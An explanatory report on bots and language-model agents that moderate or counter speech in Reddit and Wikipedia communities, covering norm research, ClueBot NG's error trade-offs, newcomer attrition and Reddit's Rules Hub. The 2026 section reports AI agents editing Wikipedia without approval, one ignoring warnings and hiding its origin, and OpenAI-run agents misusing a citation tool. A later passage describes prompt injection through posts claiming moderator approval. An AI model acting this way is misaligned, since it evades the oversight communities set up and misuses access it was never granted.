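# AI agents as moderators and counterspeakers in forums of humans and bots

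## How forums enforce norms and what an agent can do in one

An AI agent in an online forum is a program built on a language model that reads members' posts and replies to, flags or removes them. Some agents work for a forum's moderators and delete posts that break its rules. Others answer hateful comments or correct false claims but cannot remove the posts they answer. Simpler bots were doing related work, such as undoing vandalism on Wikipedia, long before language models existed.

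Most such agents work in mixed forums, where both people and automated accounts post. Reddit is a much-studied example. Its users set up and run more than 100,000 active communities, called subreddits, according to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024). *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) describes some Reddit bots that moderate, some that openly post haiku, and some undercover accounts that provoke people while passing as human. In March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that "bots must wear name tags", as PPC Land reported in *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Since 31 March, accounts that use permitted automation have carried an "App" label on their profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). An account without the label may still be a bot, since an undercover operator has little reason to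 register.

### Norms, written and unwritten

A community norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how members of a forum should behave. *Social Norms* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes norms from common habits such as brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. The entry describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people conform to a norm when they believe that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. Either belief can be wrong. In one survey the entry cites, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Forum members also have to infer what others approve of, using the posts, votes and rebukes they see, and in a forum of humans and bots, some of those come from software.

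Psychologists call what most people do the descriptive norm, and what most people approve or disapprove of the injunctive norm. The two can conflict. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital car park and watched whether 139 returning visitors dropped them on the floor. Hardly anyone approves of littering, so the injunctive norm stayed the same throughout. The researchers varied the descriptive norm by cleaning the floor on some occasions and littering it on others. On the clean floor 11 percent of visitors littered, and on the dirty floor 41 percent did. In some trials an accomplice first dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, which drew attention to the state of the floor. In those trials 6 percent littered on the clean floor and 54 percent on the dirty one. A forum whose rules forbid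 insults but whose threads are full of them has the same conflict between norms as the dirty car park.

Written rules cover only part of what a forum expects. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, estimated that about a quarter of 100,000 subreddits had rules of their own, compared with about half in a sample of more popular ones. They also found that rules come in layers. Reddit's user agreement and content policy bind the whole site. "Reddiquette", a list of 56 guidelines written by users, also addresses everyone but is an informal statement of values. Moderators can add rules for their own subreddits, and only 3 percent of the 3,789 such rules the researchers read appeared word for word in more than one subreddit.

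Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, inferred unwritten norms as well as written ones from the comments that moderators delete. They collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits had removed between May 2016 and March 2017. For each subreddit they trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into categories, to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to predict whether each community would have removed it too. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree into clusters, and three annotators read samples of the comments to name the norm behind them.

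The norms fell into three scales. Eight "macro" norms held nearly everywhere, meaning that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted removal. They include norms against racist and homophobic slurs and against personal attacks. Another 21 "meso" norms held within groups of subreddits, and 15 "micro" norms held within single subreddits. Some of the local norms would surprise an outsider. For example, moderators of r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum, tend to remove comments that only say thanks, presumably because they add nothing for other readers. Most of the norms did not appear in any written rule.

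The map of norms has gaps that affect any software built from records of deleted comments. A norm that nobody has broken leaves no deleted comments, so the method cannot find it. The annotators could not agree on a norm for 32 of the 100 topics, partly because they saw the comments without the surrounding conversations. Removals also reflect moderators' disapproval, which members may not share. One of the eight near-universal norms forbids abusing or criticising moderators, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues note that most of the offending comments came from members unhappy with how moderators had acted.

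### From a reminder to a ban

The mildest form of enforcement is a reminder of the norms before anyone has broken them. In 2016, J. Nathan Matias tested one in r/science, a subreddit for discussing new research. A message at the top of randomly chosen discussions welcomed readers and warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice. A comment counted as complying with the norms if moderators let it stand. Without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5 percent chance of complying, and the message raised this by 8.4 percent, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* reports that discussions with the message were also 70 percent more likely to draw comments from newcomers.

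Reminders do less in other settings. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of several messages as they entered a simulated news feed. One message stressed what others do, one stressed what others approve of, and five more appealed to motives such as empathy or reputation. None significantly changed how people engaged with harmful posts. This may be because the r/science message, unlike these, named specific offences in a real community and carried a threat that moderators were known to enforce. The two experiments also measured different behaviour, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

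Counterspeech is a public reply that challenges a harmful post without removing it. Bystanders, the members who follow the exchange without taking part, can therefore read both the post and the reply. The car park experiment suggests why such a reply could either discourage or encourage similar posts. People who saw the accomplice litter were less likely to litter themselves if the floor was clean and more likely to if it was dirty. Neither change was statistically significant alone, although the overall pattern was. By drawing attention to an insult, a reply might remind readers that insults are rare in a civil thread or common in a hostile one. This is only a guess about forums, because nobody in the car park rebuked anyone.

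A member can also flag a post, which reports it to the moderators, or vote it down, which makes it less prominent. Moderation in the strict sense is action by someone with authority over the forum, most commonly removing a post or banning an account. When Reddit moderators remove a comment, they tend to delete the replies beneath it too, including blameless ones. Chandrasekharan and colleagues had to discard more than a million such replies before they could study the rest.

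### Three positions for an agent

An agent's power over a member depends on its position in the forum. A community's moderators or the platform company give a moderator agent the power to remove posts or ban accounts, and they can take it back. Moderators have long delegated much of this work to bots. In the sample behind *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), a study of moderators' work on Reddit, only 39 of 967 moderator accounts were bots, but they carried out 73 percent of the 25,812 moderation actions in a day. The best-known bot, AutoModerator, follows rules that each subreddit's moderators write for it. Some subreddits let it remove everything that matches a rule, and others use it to sort comments for a person to review. Either way, moderators often end up checking its removals or dealing with complaints about them.

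A counterspeaker agent replies to hateful or false posts but cannot delete them or punish anyone. Its operator may be the platform or a research team that no one in the community has heard of. The people it answers can argue with it, ignore it or insult it.

An agent can also rebuke others as an ordinary participant, one that is in the forum to chat, ask questions or promote something and has no assigned role in enforcing norms. It may still influence people. *A new sociology of humans and machines* reports that Reddit users who reply to joke bots pick up the bots' wording and mood, even when they know that a simple script is behind the account. But echoing a haiku bot is weak evidence that people would heed a bot that scolds them.

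### One sarcastic comment and three kinds of software

An agent has to identify the posts that break a norm before it can act on them. Suppose someone in r/science comments on a study of religious diets: "its obvious god is really keen on what one eats and dinner etiquette". The thread is invented, but Chandrasekharan and colleagues quote the comment as a real example of the jokes and sarcasm that a cluster of 22 subreddits, including r/science, tends to remove.

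A keyword filter compares the comment with a list of forbidden words or patterns. The comment contains no slur or suspicious link, so it stays up. Adding "god" to the list would catch it, along with every serious comment about religion that uses the word. These filters also take down documentation of abuses, as the Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* notes, because a report on violent speech contains many of the same words as the speech.

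A trained classifier works from examples instead of a list. Its developers give it comments that moderators removed and comments that they left alone, and it computes which words and short phrases are associated with removal. Platforms have used such classifiers for moderation since about 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). The classifiers in the 2018 study did well on this comment, with those of most subreddits in the cluster predicting that moderators would remove it. But they used only single words and phrases of up to three words, without capitals, punctuation or the rest of the thread. They would probably have made the same prediction if a member had written nearly the same sentence in earnest, to sum up what a scripture demands.

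A language model can work from the rule itself, such as "no jokes", which its operator writes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any post. The operator can also supply the surrounding thread. With both, the model can detect when a poster means the opposite of what they wrote. AutoModerator matches words and patterns, whereas the Rules Hub that Reddit was introducing in 2026 uses language models to assess whether a post violates a rule's "intent", as Horne (2026) reports in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*. A model can still make mistakes, such as reading irony into a clumsy but sincere remark. The rule "no jokes" also doesn't specify whether a serious point with a joke attached may stay, so that depends on the model's output.

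Leaving the sarcastic comment up in r/science is a false negative, because the software treats a violation as acceptable. Removing the earnest version is a false positive, because the software treats an acceptable post as a violation. Whether a decision is an error depends on whose norm is the standard. The subreddit r/atheism falls in a different cluster, for which the study lists no norm against jokes, so removing the sarcastic comment there would be a false positive.

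A moderation system that misses fewer violations usually flags more harmless content, and vice versa. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), researchers set their classifiers to catch 99 percent of violations, so they paid people to check a sample of the flagged content for false alarms. A system can also do badly on both measures. In July 2026, the digital-rights group EFF recounted leaked internal Meta documents showing that the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time, while hate speech often got through.

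### Five questions to ask of any such agent

1. Whose norms does it enforce? They might be the platform's policy, the rules that a subreddit's moderators wrote, the habits of its members, or the preferences of whoever built the agent.

2. Does enforcement work? The people whose posts it acts on may behave better afterwards, or no differently. An intervention can also backfire, that is, increase the behaviour it was meant to reduce. Bystanders may change even where the offender does not.

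3. How do people react to it? Members may accept a rebuke from a person and resent the same words from a bot. Perceived legitimacy means that members do accept an enforcer's authority. Legitimacy means that they have good reason to, and an agent can have either one without the other.

4. Who can contest a decision? When AutoModerator removes a post it can leave a reply that gives the reason, identifies itself as a bot and invites the author to write to the moderators. That helps only if a person reads the message and can restore the post.

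5. What happens when one model serves many communities? A subreddit's moderators make mistakes in one subreddit, whereas a shared model can repeat a mistake, or a preference, in thousands. A 2025 declaration by free-expression officials of the United Nations and three regional bodies, which EFF quotes, warns that AI moderation risks "homogenisation of expression". A more far-reaching worry is value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes very hard to change, even for people who want to change it.

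## Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bots

Wikipedia has the longest well-documented record of software enforcing norms on people. In 2006 vandals were adding references to Squidward, a cartoon character, to articles across the site. The administrator Tawker wrote a bot that undid new edits containing telltale text. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, describe it as the first of the "vandal fighter" bots. By mid-2012 the most active of these, ClueBot NG, was undoing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, with a median delay of five seconds.

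Anti-vandalism bots enforce a norm that hardly anyone who writes for an encyclopedia disputes. Vandalism means editing in order to damage, for example by inserting slurs or deliberate falsehoods. The difficulties come from edits that only look like vandalism, and from what happens to the people who made them.

### How ClueBot NG handles an edit

Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, and the change usually appears at once. ClueBot NG follows the live feed of changes and compares each article before and after the edit. It turns the difference into numbers, such as how much text the editor removed or how much of the new text is in capitals. A Bayesian classifier adds an estimate based on how often the words in the edit have appeared in past vandalism and in past good edits. A neural network trained on edits that volunteers labelled by hand then combines all these numbers into one score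 between 0 and 1, with higher scores for edits that more closely resemble known vandalism.

If the score is above a threshold, the bot checks for a few exceptions. It spares editors with a long record and few warnings, and it normally doesn't undo the same person's work on the same page twice in a day. If no exception applies, it restores the previous version of the article, which Wikipedians call a revert, and posts a warning on the editor's talk page, where others can leave that person messages. Repeated vandalism leads to sterner warnings and eventually a report to the administrators, who can block the account.

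The first warning says that it comes from a computer program that sometimes makes mistakes, and it links to a form for reporting them. It also invites editors who meant well to delete the warning and make the edit again. The bot usually won't revert the second attempt because of the once-a-day limit. Volunteers review the reports, and the corrected cases can become training examples for the network.

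Some people found this arrangement forbidding from the start, though it is fairly generous in principle. In November 2010, during the bot's trial, one participant wrote that it was discouraging for a user to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeal. The comment appears in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), next to another editor's examples of good-faith edits that the bot had undone.

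### What the threshold costs

ClueBot NG's developers decide what share of good edits they are prepared to revert by mistake, then use labelled edits to calculate the score threshold that keeps the bot within that limit. At the trial in November 2010 the limit was 0.25 percent, which someone replying to the complaints described as "generally" accepted. The bot's own Wikipedia page later listed a stricter limit of 0.1 percent, at which the bot catches about 40 percent of vandalism, compared with about 55 percent at the old limit. These are the developers' own measurements, and they leave out the effect of the exceptions, which spare some good edits and let through a little more vandalism.

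Suppose newcomers make 10,000 edits, of which 2,000 are vandalism. Of the 8,000 good edits, the bot wrongly reverts 0.1 percent at the strict setting and 0.25 percent at the loose one.

| Share of good edits the bot may revert | Good edits reverted | Vandalism reverted | Vandalism left for people to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (strict) | 8 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 0.25 percent (loose) | 20 | 1,100 | 900 |

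Moving from the strict setting to the loose one removes another 300 pieces of vandalism, but also 12 more good edits. Whether the loose setting is better depends on how easily volunteers can find the 300 themselves and how many of the 12 editors leave for good, neither of which the bot's score measures.

The false-positive setting is also easy to misread. It refers to the share of good edits that the bot reverts, but an editor who has just been warned might want to know what share of the bot's reverts are wrong. In the example, that is 8 out of 808 at the strict setting, or about 1 percent. If only 200 of the 10,000 edits were vandalism, the loose setting would catch 110 of them and revert about 25 good edits, so nearly one revert in five would be a mistake. With the same software and setting, the share of mistaken reverts rises as vandalism becomes rarer, so a bot tuned for a page under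 constant attack can work poorly on a quiet one.

A small error rate also affects many people on a site this size. If 1 percent of ClueBot NG's 40,000 monthly reverts were mistakes, the bot would wrongly accuse about 400 people of vandalism each month.

### How a bot gets permission

Wikipedia's bot policy requires every bot on the English-language site to be harmless and useful, to have approval, to run from its own account and to have a responsible operator. To get approval, the operator posts a public request describing what the bot will do, and any member may comment. A volunteer committee, the Bot Approvals Group, can then order a trial, review the results and approve or refuse the bot. The account must make clear who runs it, according to Wikipedia's dictionary of bot terms. If an approved bot malfunctions, an administrator can stop it by blocking its account.

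Wikipedia's approval process for bots can take weeks and depends on a named operator who responds to reviewers. *Bots/Requests for approval/CopyPatrolBot* (2024) records that a reviewer gave the bot a 30-day trial on 13 March and asked for a report afterwards. On 30 April, the same reviewer posted a notice that the operator's attention was needed.

Wikipedians have not always accepted the committee's authority. In May 2007, one nominated it for deletion, calling it a "massive bureaucracy" that seemed to enforce itself, according to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. The committee survived and tried letting any experienced bot operator join. It ended that experiment in February 2008, after a member who had nominated himself hastily approved a bot that broke the bot policy. The committee then began to advertise nominations on the page where Wikipedians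 choose administrators, hoping to involve more of the community in the decision.

Low turnout in approval discussions has been a more persistent problem. An editor in an old discussion, *Bots/Requests for approval/Archive 5*, complained that members took an interest in a bot's approval only after it had done something they disliked, when it was usually already running. The same editor pointed out that a trial of 50 edits or two days shows little beyond whether a bot works technically. A trial that short could show that ClueBot NG occasionally reverts the wrong edit, but not whether newcomers stop contributing over the following months.

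### Newcomers who meant well

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then started to fall. Halfaker and colleagues suspected that the site's defences against bad edits were gradually driving away good editors, and they looked for evidence of this.

They first had to separate well-meaning newcomers from vandals, who presumably get reverted often and leave early however they are treated. They sampled 100 new accounts from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three experienced Wikipedians then judged each newcomer by their first session's edits, without seeing the dates. "Desirable" newcomers made valuable edits or at least seemed to be trying. In a test batch that all five people rated, 93.6 percent of individual ratings agreed with the group on who was desirable. A newcomer "survived" if they edited again between two and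 six months after their first session.

The sharpest change came within a year. In the first half of 2006, other editors or bots reverted 6.1 percent of desirable newcomers during their first session. A year later, they reverted 18.2 percent. Over the same period, the survival rate of desirable newcomers fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent, and it had not recovered when the data ended.

Two trends moving together do not establish a cause, so the researchers also compared individuals. They fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome, to data on 1,708 desirable newcomers. They accounted for the year each person joined and how many edits they made in their first session. A revert lowered the odds of survival by about 40 percent. Having work deleted, which for a newcomer often means losing a whole new article, lowered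 the odds by a little more than half.

Reverts made with automated tools were associated with a further drop. The estimated reduction is almost 90 percent on top of the effect of an ordinary revert, but it is very imprecise (p = .047), with a margin of error running from about 3 percent to about 99 percent. In a separate sample of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, the extra reduction in the odds was about half, with a much narrower margin. However, that sample includes vandals, whom the tools are meant to catch. The study therefore gives good evidence that well-meaning people tend to leave after being reverted, but much weaker evidence that automated tools make them more likely to leave.

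"Tool" also covers programs that people operate. Most tool-assisted reverts of newcomers came from people using programs such as Huggle, which shows a volunteer one suspicious edit after another and lets them accept or reject each with a click. ClueBot NG cannot have started the decline, because its trial took place more than three years after the peak.

What the tools did change was the conversation after a revert. A widely cited piece of Wikipedia advice is that editors should be bold in making changes, others should revert what they disagree with, and both should then discuss it on the article's talk page. Halfaker and colleagues counted how often an established editor replied when a newcomer they had reverted tried to start that discussion:

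| How the established editor made the revert | Share who replied to the newcomer |
|---|---|
| By hand (2010) | 56 percent |
| With Twinkle, a set of extra buttons for the ordinary website | 53 percent |
| With Huggle | 7 percent |

Twinkle and Huggle both automate part of the job, but people who used Twinkle replied almost as often as people who used no tool. Huggle users' low reply rate may therefore be due more to its design, which immediately shows them the next suspicious edit, than to automation. Impatient volunteers may also prefer Huggle. The major bots never replied because nobody had programmed them to, but 918 newcomers tried a total of 2,250 times to start a discussion after a bot or tool reverted their edits. A form for reporting mistakes can't replace discussion, because it can get an edit restored but doesn't teach the newcomer what the community wanted instead.

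Halfaker and colleagues had the impression that most rejections of desirable newcomers came from misunderstandings of the community's norms. An experienced editor can rewrite a clumsy contribution to fit those norms, but a program that offers only "accept" and "reject" doesn't provide that option. The researchers suspect that such programs encouraged Wikipedians to revert edits they would once have repaired.

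### Rules that newcomers could no longer change

A newcomer who breaks a rule might try to change it. Members can edit Wikipedia's policies and guidelines, which are themselves wiki pages, and in the early years many newer editors helped to write them. Members accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies or guidelines in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. The acceptance rate then stayed at about 7.5 percent, while the number of proposals fell to 16 in 2011.

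Changing an existing rule also became harder. Halfaker and colleagues analysed 120,535 edits to pages that set out norms and found that other editors were increasingly likely to revert them. Edits by newer editors fared worse than edits by veterans. Newer editors had more success with essays, which are pages of advice that any member may write and nobody has to follow. Essay-writing grew as policy-writing declined.

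The advice to discuss a revert is only an essay, so it has little effect on the bots and Huggle, which have the accept-or-reject decision built in. Someone who wanted every revert to come with a conversation would have had to persuade the people who write the tools. This resembles value lock-in on a small scale, although veteran editors did the most to entrench this approach and could still have changed it.

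### Other explanations, and other wikis

By 2007 Wikipedia had articles on most obvious subjects, so it may have been running out of things to write. Newcomers were working on longer, more complete articles, where a contribution is easier to get wrong. Halfaker and colleagues reply that there was plenty left to do, because only 0.362 percent of articles had reached the site's own "good" standard. But improving a mediocre article is harder than starting a missing one, so the easy work may still have gone. Benjamin Mako Hill, a communication researcher who has studied many such projects, also rejects the idea that the work was running out and argues that contributing became harder, according to the University of Washington's *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites*.

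The newcomers might also have got worse. The share of newcomers rated desirable fell from 92.2 percent in early 2005 to 79.8 percent in early 2006, but then held roughly steady while survival fell sharply. The raters could have missed a subtler decline, because "desirable" covers both excellent contributors and people who tried and failed. If more of the newcomers were people who tried and failed, Wikipedians would have had reason to revert more of them.

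Wikipedia was also changing its aims. In 2006 its co-founder Jimmy Wales urged members to put quality ahead of quantity, and after a notorious libel case they tightened the rules for biographies of living people. Reverts would probably have risen after that even if volunteers had made every one by hand. On this view, people chose a stricter policy and the tools made it easy to apply.

Outside events are the easiest rival explanation to test, because they would have affected other wikis too. Facebook and smartphones were spreading just as Wikipedia's decline began, and either could have drawn volunteers away. In *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (2018), TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated much of the analysis on 769 wikis hosted by Wikia, a company that lets anyone start a wiki. The wikis were founded at different times, but the average one grew,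 levelled off and declined at a similar age. This makes a common outside cause unlikely, as the researchers explain in the Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018).

Most of the other findings also held up on Wikia. Newcomers whose edits were reverted were less likely to continue, reverts became more common as a wiki aged, and newer editors found it harder to change the pages that set out the rules. TeBlunthuis and colleagues did not separate well-meaning newcomers from vandals, partly because they could not read many of the languages involved, but they found signs that vandalism was rarer on Wikia than on Wikipedia.

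The replication could not test the effect of bots because Wikia had too few of them. Hundreds of its communities still went through the same rise and decline with hardly any automated enforcement, so bots cannot be necessary for that pattern, though they may have made Wikipedia's decline steeper. The more general cause seems to be that established members of a volunteer project become protective of what they have built. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill likewise describe entrenched leadership in many projects that were supposed to be open and democratic. But the Community Data Science Collective acknowledges in its post that no existing research, including its own, explains the pattern satisfactorily.

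### Language-model agents in 2026

Unlike ClueBot NG, which can only undo edits and post standard messages, an agent built on a language model can also write articles, cite policy and argue with the people who revert it. One such agent, using the account TomWikiAssist, began creating and editing Wikipedia articles on subjects such as AI safety in the first week of March 2026. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style and raised the matter on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. An editor blocked it for unapproved bot scripts, according to Gizmodo. The agent acknowledged on its blog that it had never applied for approval.

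The dispute continued on the account's talk page, which blocked users can normally still edit. One editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude models stop responding. The string had worked once before, but this time the agent posted a complaint citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment and asked uninvolved editors to take up its case. Editors then removed its access to the talk page too. These rules exist to protect people, and they did not settle whether software could appeal to them.

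The case also exposed a weakness in the bot rules, which Wikipedians wrote with fast, repetitive programs in mind. An agent can edit at a person's pace. TomWikiAssist admitted what it was when challenged, but on 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that hid its origin. Requiring approval and a named operator gives members some control over bots whose owners come forward, but does little to help them find the others.

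On 20 March, editors voted 40 to 2 to bar contributors from using language models to generate or rewrite article text, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The earlier guideline had covered only whole new articles. Contributors may still use a model to suggest small corrections to their own writing or to help with a translation, provided they check the result. Ilyas Lebleu proposed the change with both agents and careless humans in mind. An agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", Lebleu says in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The ban was still in force in late October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

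Jimmy Wales similarly said in June that Wikipedia would not let AI edit articles directly because AI could not be trusted to do so, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*. But he saw a use for agents that alert human editors to obscure news they would otherwise miss, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026).

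On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had run. Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* that some of the edits were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. None were on pages that general readers see, according to the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Other communities have also had uninvited agents.

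The March guideline covers writing articles, which ClueBot NG does not do. A language-model agent that only reverted vandalism would apparently fall under the older bot policy. Its operator would have to file a public request, give a name and run a trial, as ClueBot NG's operators did in 2010.

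## Reddit's Rules Hub and the rules that volunteers write

A subreddit's moderators can switch on automated enforcement without consulting the members, whereas anyone who wants to run a bot on Wikipedia has to ask the community first. Since August 2026, moderators of newly created subreddits have been able to use a language model for some of this enforcement through Rules Hub, a tool that Reddit provides.

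ClueBot NG enforces a single norm that nearly all Wikipedians share, but Rules Hub has to apply whatever rules volunteers write. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 communities for *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025). Some rules are specific to one subject. According to *LLM-Mod* (2024), an early test of a language model as a Reddit moderator, r/AskHistorians bans "what if" questions. In r/changemyview, where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds, posts may not be neutral.

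### From a written rule to a removed post

A moderator first chooses which of the subreddit's rules the software should enforce and what should happen when a post breaks one. Reddit gives the options as "send to queue, filter, or remove", according to Social Media Today. The queue lists items waiting for a moderator's attention. A filtered post stays hidden until a moderator approves it, and a removed post stays down unless someone restores it. When a member submits a post or comment, the model checks it against the intent of the rule.

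The same mistake does much more harm under some of these options than others. When the model mistakes a friendly joke for an insult, a person reads the joke and dismisses the report if the moderator chose the queue. If the moderator chose removal, the joke disappears without human review, and its author may have to complain to get it back.

Horne reports that moderators can try a rule on older posts before turning it on and can read logs that show why the system acted. The trial run is probably the better safeguard, because it shows moderators where the model's decisions differ from their own past decisions. A moderator who automated a rule to save time may not read the logs.

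Reddit tested Rules Hub for several months with moderators from more than 700 communities. In August it announced the results in r/modnews, a subreddit for news about moderation, and opened the tool to new subreddits. It planned a wider release later in 2026 but said the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Starting with new subreddits avoids disrupting systems that already work, but it means many of the tool's first users have hardly any old posts to try a rule on.

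### Automod and the moderators' replies

Older subreddits have usually relied on AutoModerator's word and pattern filters to enforce their rules. A filter for "what if" will catch most of the hypothetical questions that r/AskHistorians forbids, but it will miss one that asks where Alexander the Great would have marched next if he had lived longer.

Maintaining these patterns takes work. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that Shagun Jhaver, a doctoral student who had moderated several subreddits, and three colleagues interviewed 16 other moderators of popular subreddits about Automod. Automod saved them time, but people still had to correct its mistakes. A subreddit can also depend on patterns written years ago by someone who has since left.

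Reddit intends to eventually replace Automod's enforcement work with Rules Hub and two related tools: Post & Comment Guidance, which warns people while they are writing, and Safety Filters, which catches harmful content. Automod's other functions will stay, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Reddit promised not to change any subreddit's existing enforcement until it had tested and proved the replacements with moderators.

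Some moderators were unconvinced. Scott, in *Reddit mods*, quotes one who wrote on r/modnews that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only 2 of their subreddit's 8 rules. Another told Reddit to stop fixing things that were not broken. Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automod, though the goal was still to move subreddits over to the new tool. Two complaints aren't enough to tell what moderators in general think, and contented users have less reason to reply to an announcement, but the concession makes it more likely that Rules Hub does fall short of Automod.

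Some rules require information beyond the text of a post. r/OutOfTheLoop, where people ask about news they have missed, discourages questions that others have asked recently. The model in *LLM-Mod* could not enforce this rule because the researchers had not given it the subreddit's recent posts. Many subreddits also require a minimum account age, which Automod can check by comparing two numbers. Even a more capable language model could not enforce either rule unless Reddit supplied the missing information.

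The argument about Rules Hub also follows a history of distrust. In 2023 Reddit began charging outside developers for access to its data, which put several popular apps out of business and set off a sitewide protest. Reddit is now tightening access further and requiring outside apps to move to its own Developer Platform. A moderator who dislikes Rules Hub might write a bot instead, but would increasingly have to run it on software that Reddit controls.

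### Why Reddit wants it

Reddit mainly argues that a model can apply rules with more nuance than a keyword filter. By comparing each post with the purpose of the rule, the model could in principle avoid the filter's mistakes, and moderators would no longer have to translate their rules into patterns.

Newcomers might benefit too. Many subreddits automatically block accounts that are too new or have too little karma, the points users earn when others vote for their posts. Reddit describes these thresholds as "invisible barriers" and wants communities to rely on them less. The thresholds exist because spammers and people evading bans also tend to use new accounts. If software could tell a spammer from a beginner by what they write, moderators could let the beginner in. Stuff (2026) accepts this reasoning but points out that it assumes a moderator that always acts fairly and for the good of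 the community.

The third consideration is labour. When *LLM-Mod* appeared, r/AskReddit had 44.7 million members and 33 volunteer moderators, who had to handle thousands of posts a day. An automated moderator could save them time, but how much depends on how it is set up. If it sends every suspected violation to the queue, moderators still have to read them all, including some they might never have seen otherwise. It saves the most time when it removes posts by itself, but its mistakes also do the most harm then.

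### A subreddit's rule as one layer of a prompt

Rules Hub uses policy-as-prompt, which means giving a language model a written policy and asking it to apply that policy to a post. Changing the policy behind a trained classifier can mean collecting new examples and training it again, whereas here a moderator can in theory change how the software behaves by editing a sentence. Companies have built models for applying written policies, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a developer's policy and returns a decision on a post with an explanation.

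The model receives other instructions besides the moderator's sentence. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack", in which instructions from the company that made the model come first, then those from the business that builds a product with it, then those from the product's users. The model is supposed to follow a lower instruction only where that instruction agrees with the ones above.

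In a tool such as Rules Hub, a subreddit's rule ranks below the instructions of both the model's maker and Reddit. A comedy subreddit, for example, might invite members to post photographs of themselves for strangers to mock. Its rules allow cruel jokes about a person's haircut but forbid compliments. If the model's maker has instructed the model to treat mockery of individuals as harassment, the model may report the jokes and ignore the compliments. The moderators could keep rewriting their rule without fixing the problem, because they cannot change the maker's instruction.

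A hierarchy of rules can be reasonable. Reddit's content policy already takes precedence over any subreddit's rules, and few people would want moderators to be able to switch off its protections. Anyone can read that policy and quote it in an argument. With an AI moderator, however, members and moderators may never see the instructions that override their own rules, or learn when someone changes them. A new version of the model may also interpret the same rule differently.

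The hierarchy is also meant to protect moderators from the posts themselves. A language model receives posts as text, just as it receives its instructions, so someone can write a post that addresses the model directly, for example by claiming that the moderators have already approved it. This is a form of prompt injection. A well-behaved model judges the claim as part of the post, but models do not always do this.

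### Objections to moderating by prompt

Neumann and colleagues argue that, for all these reasons, a written prompt cannot guarantee how a model will behave. They want organisations to test how much a model's decisions change when someone rewords the prompt or alters another layer of the stack. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, tested the effect of rewording. It gave models a comment along with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and tried eleven versions of the instructions on four models with downloadable weights. The wording affected the results, though less so for larger models. Sensitivity to wording may therefore shrink as models improve, but better models will not make the upper layers of the stack any more visible to a subreddit's members.

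The other objections would apply even to a model that followed every instruction perfectly. When moderators apply a rule themselves, they discuss hard cases, notice changes in members' behavior and learn where the rule is badly written. Neumann and colleagues expect moderators who hand over this work to lose some of that expertise, and with it the ability to update the rules as the community changes. They also expect communities to start phrasing rules to suit the model, so that the limits of what software can enforce gradually affect the rules' content.

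Automod already raises a version of this problem, because moderators have for years turned their rules into patterns that most members could not read or discuss. A rule in plain English is much easier to argue about, so Rules Hub could make enforcement more open if members can read the text that the model receives. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators may prefer to keep that text private because they fear that people will use it to evade the rules.

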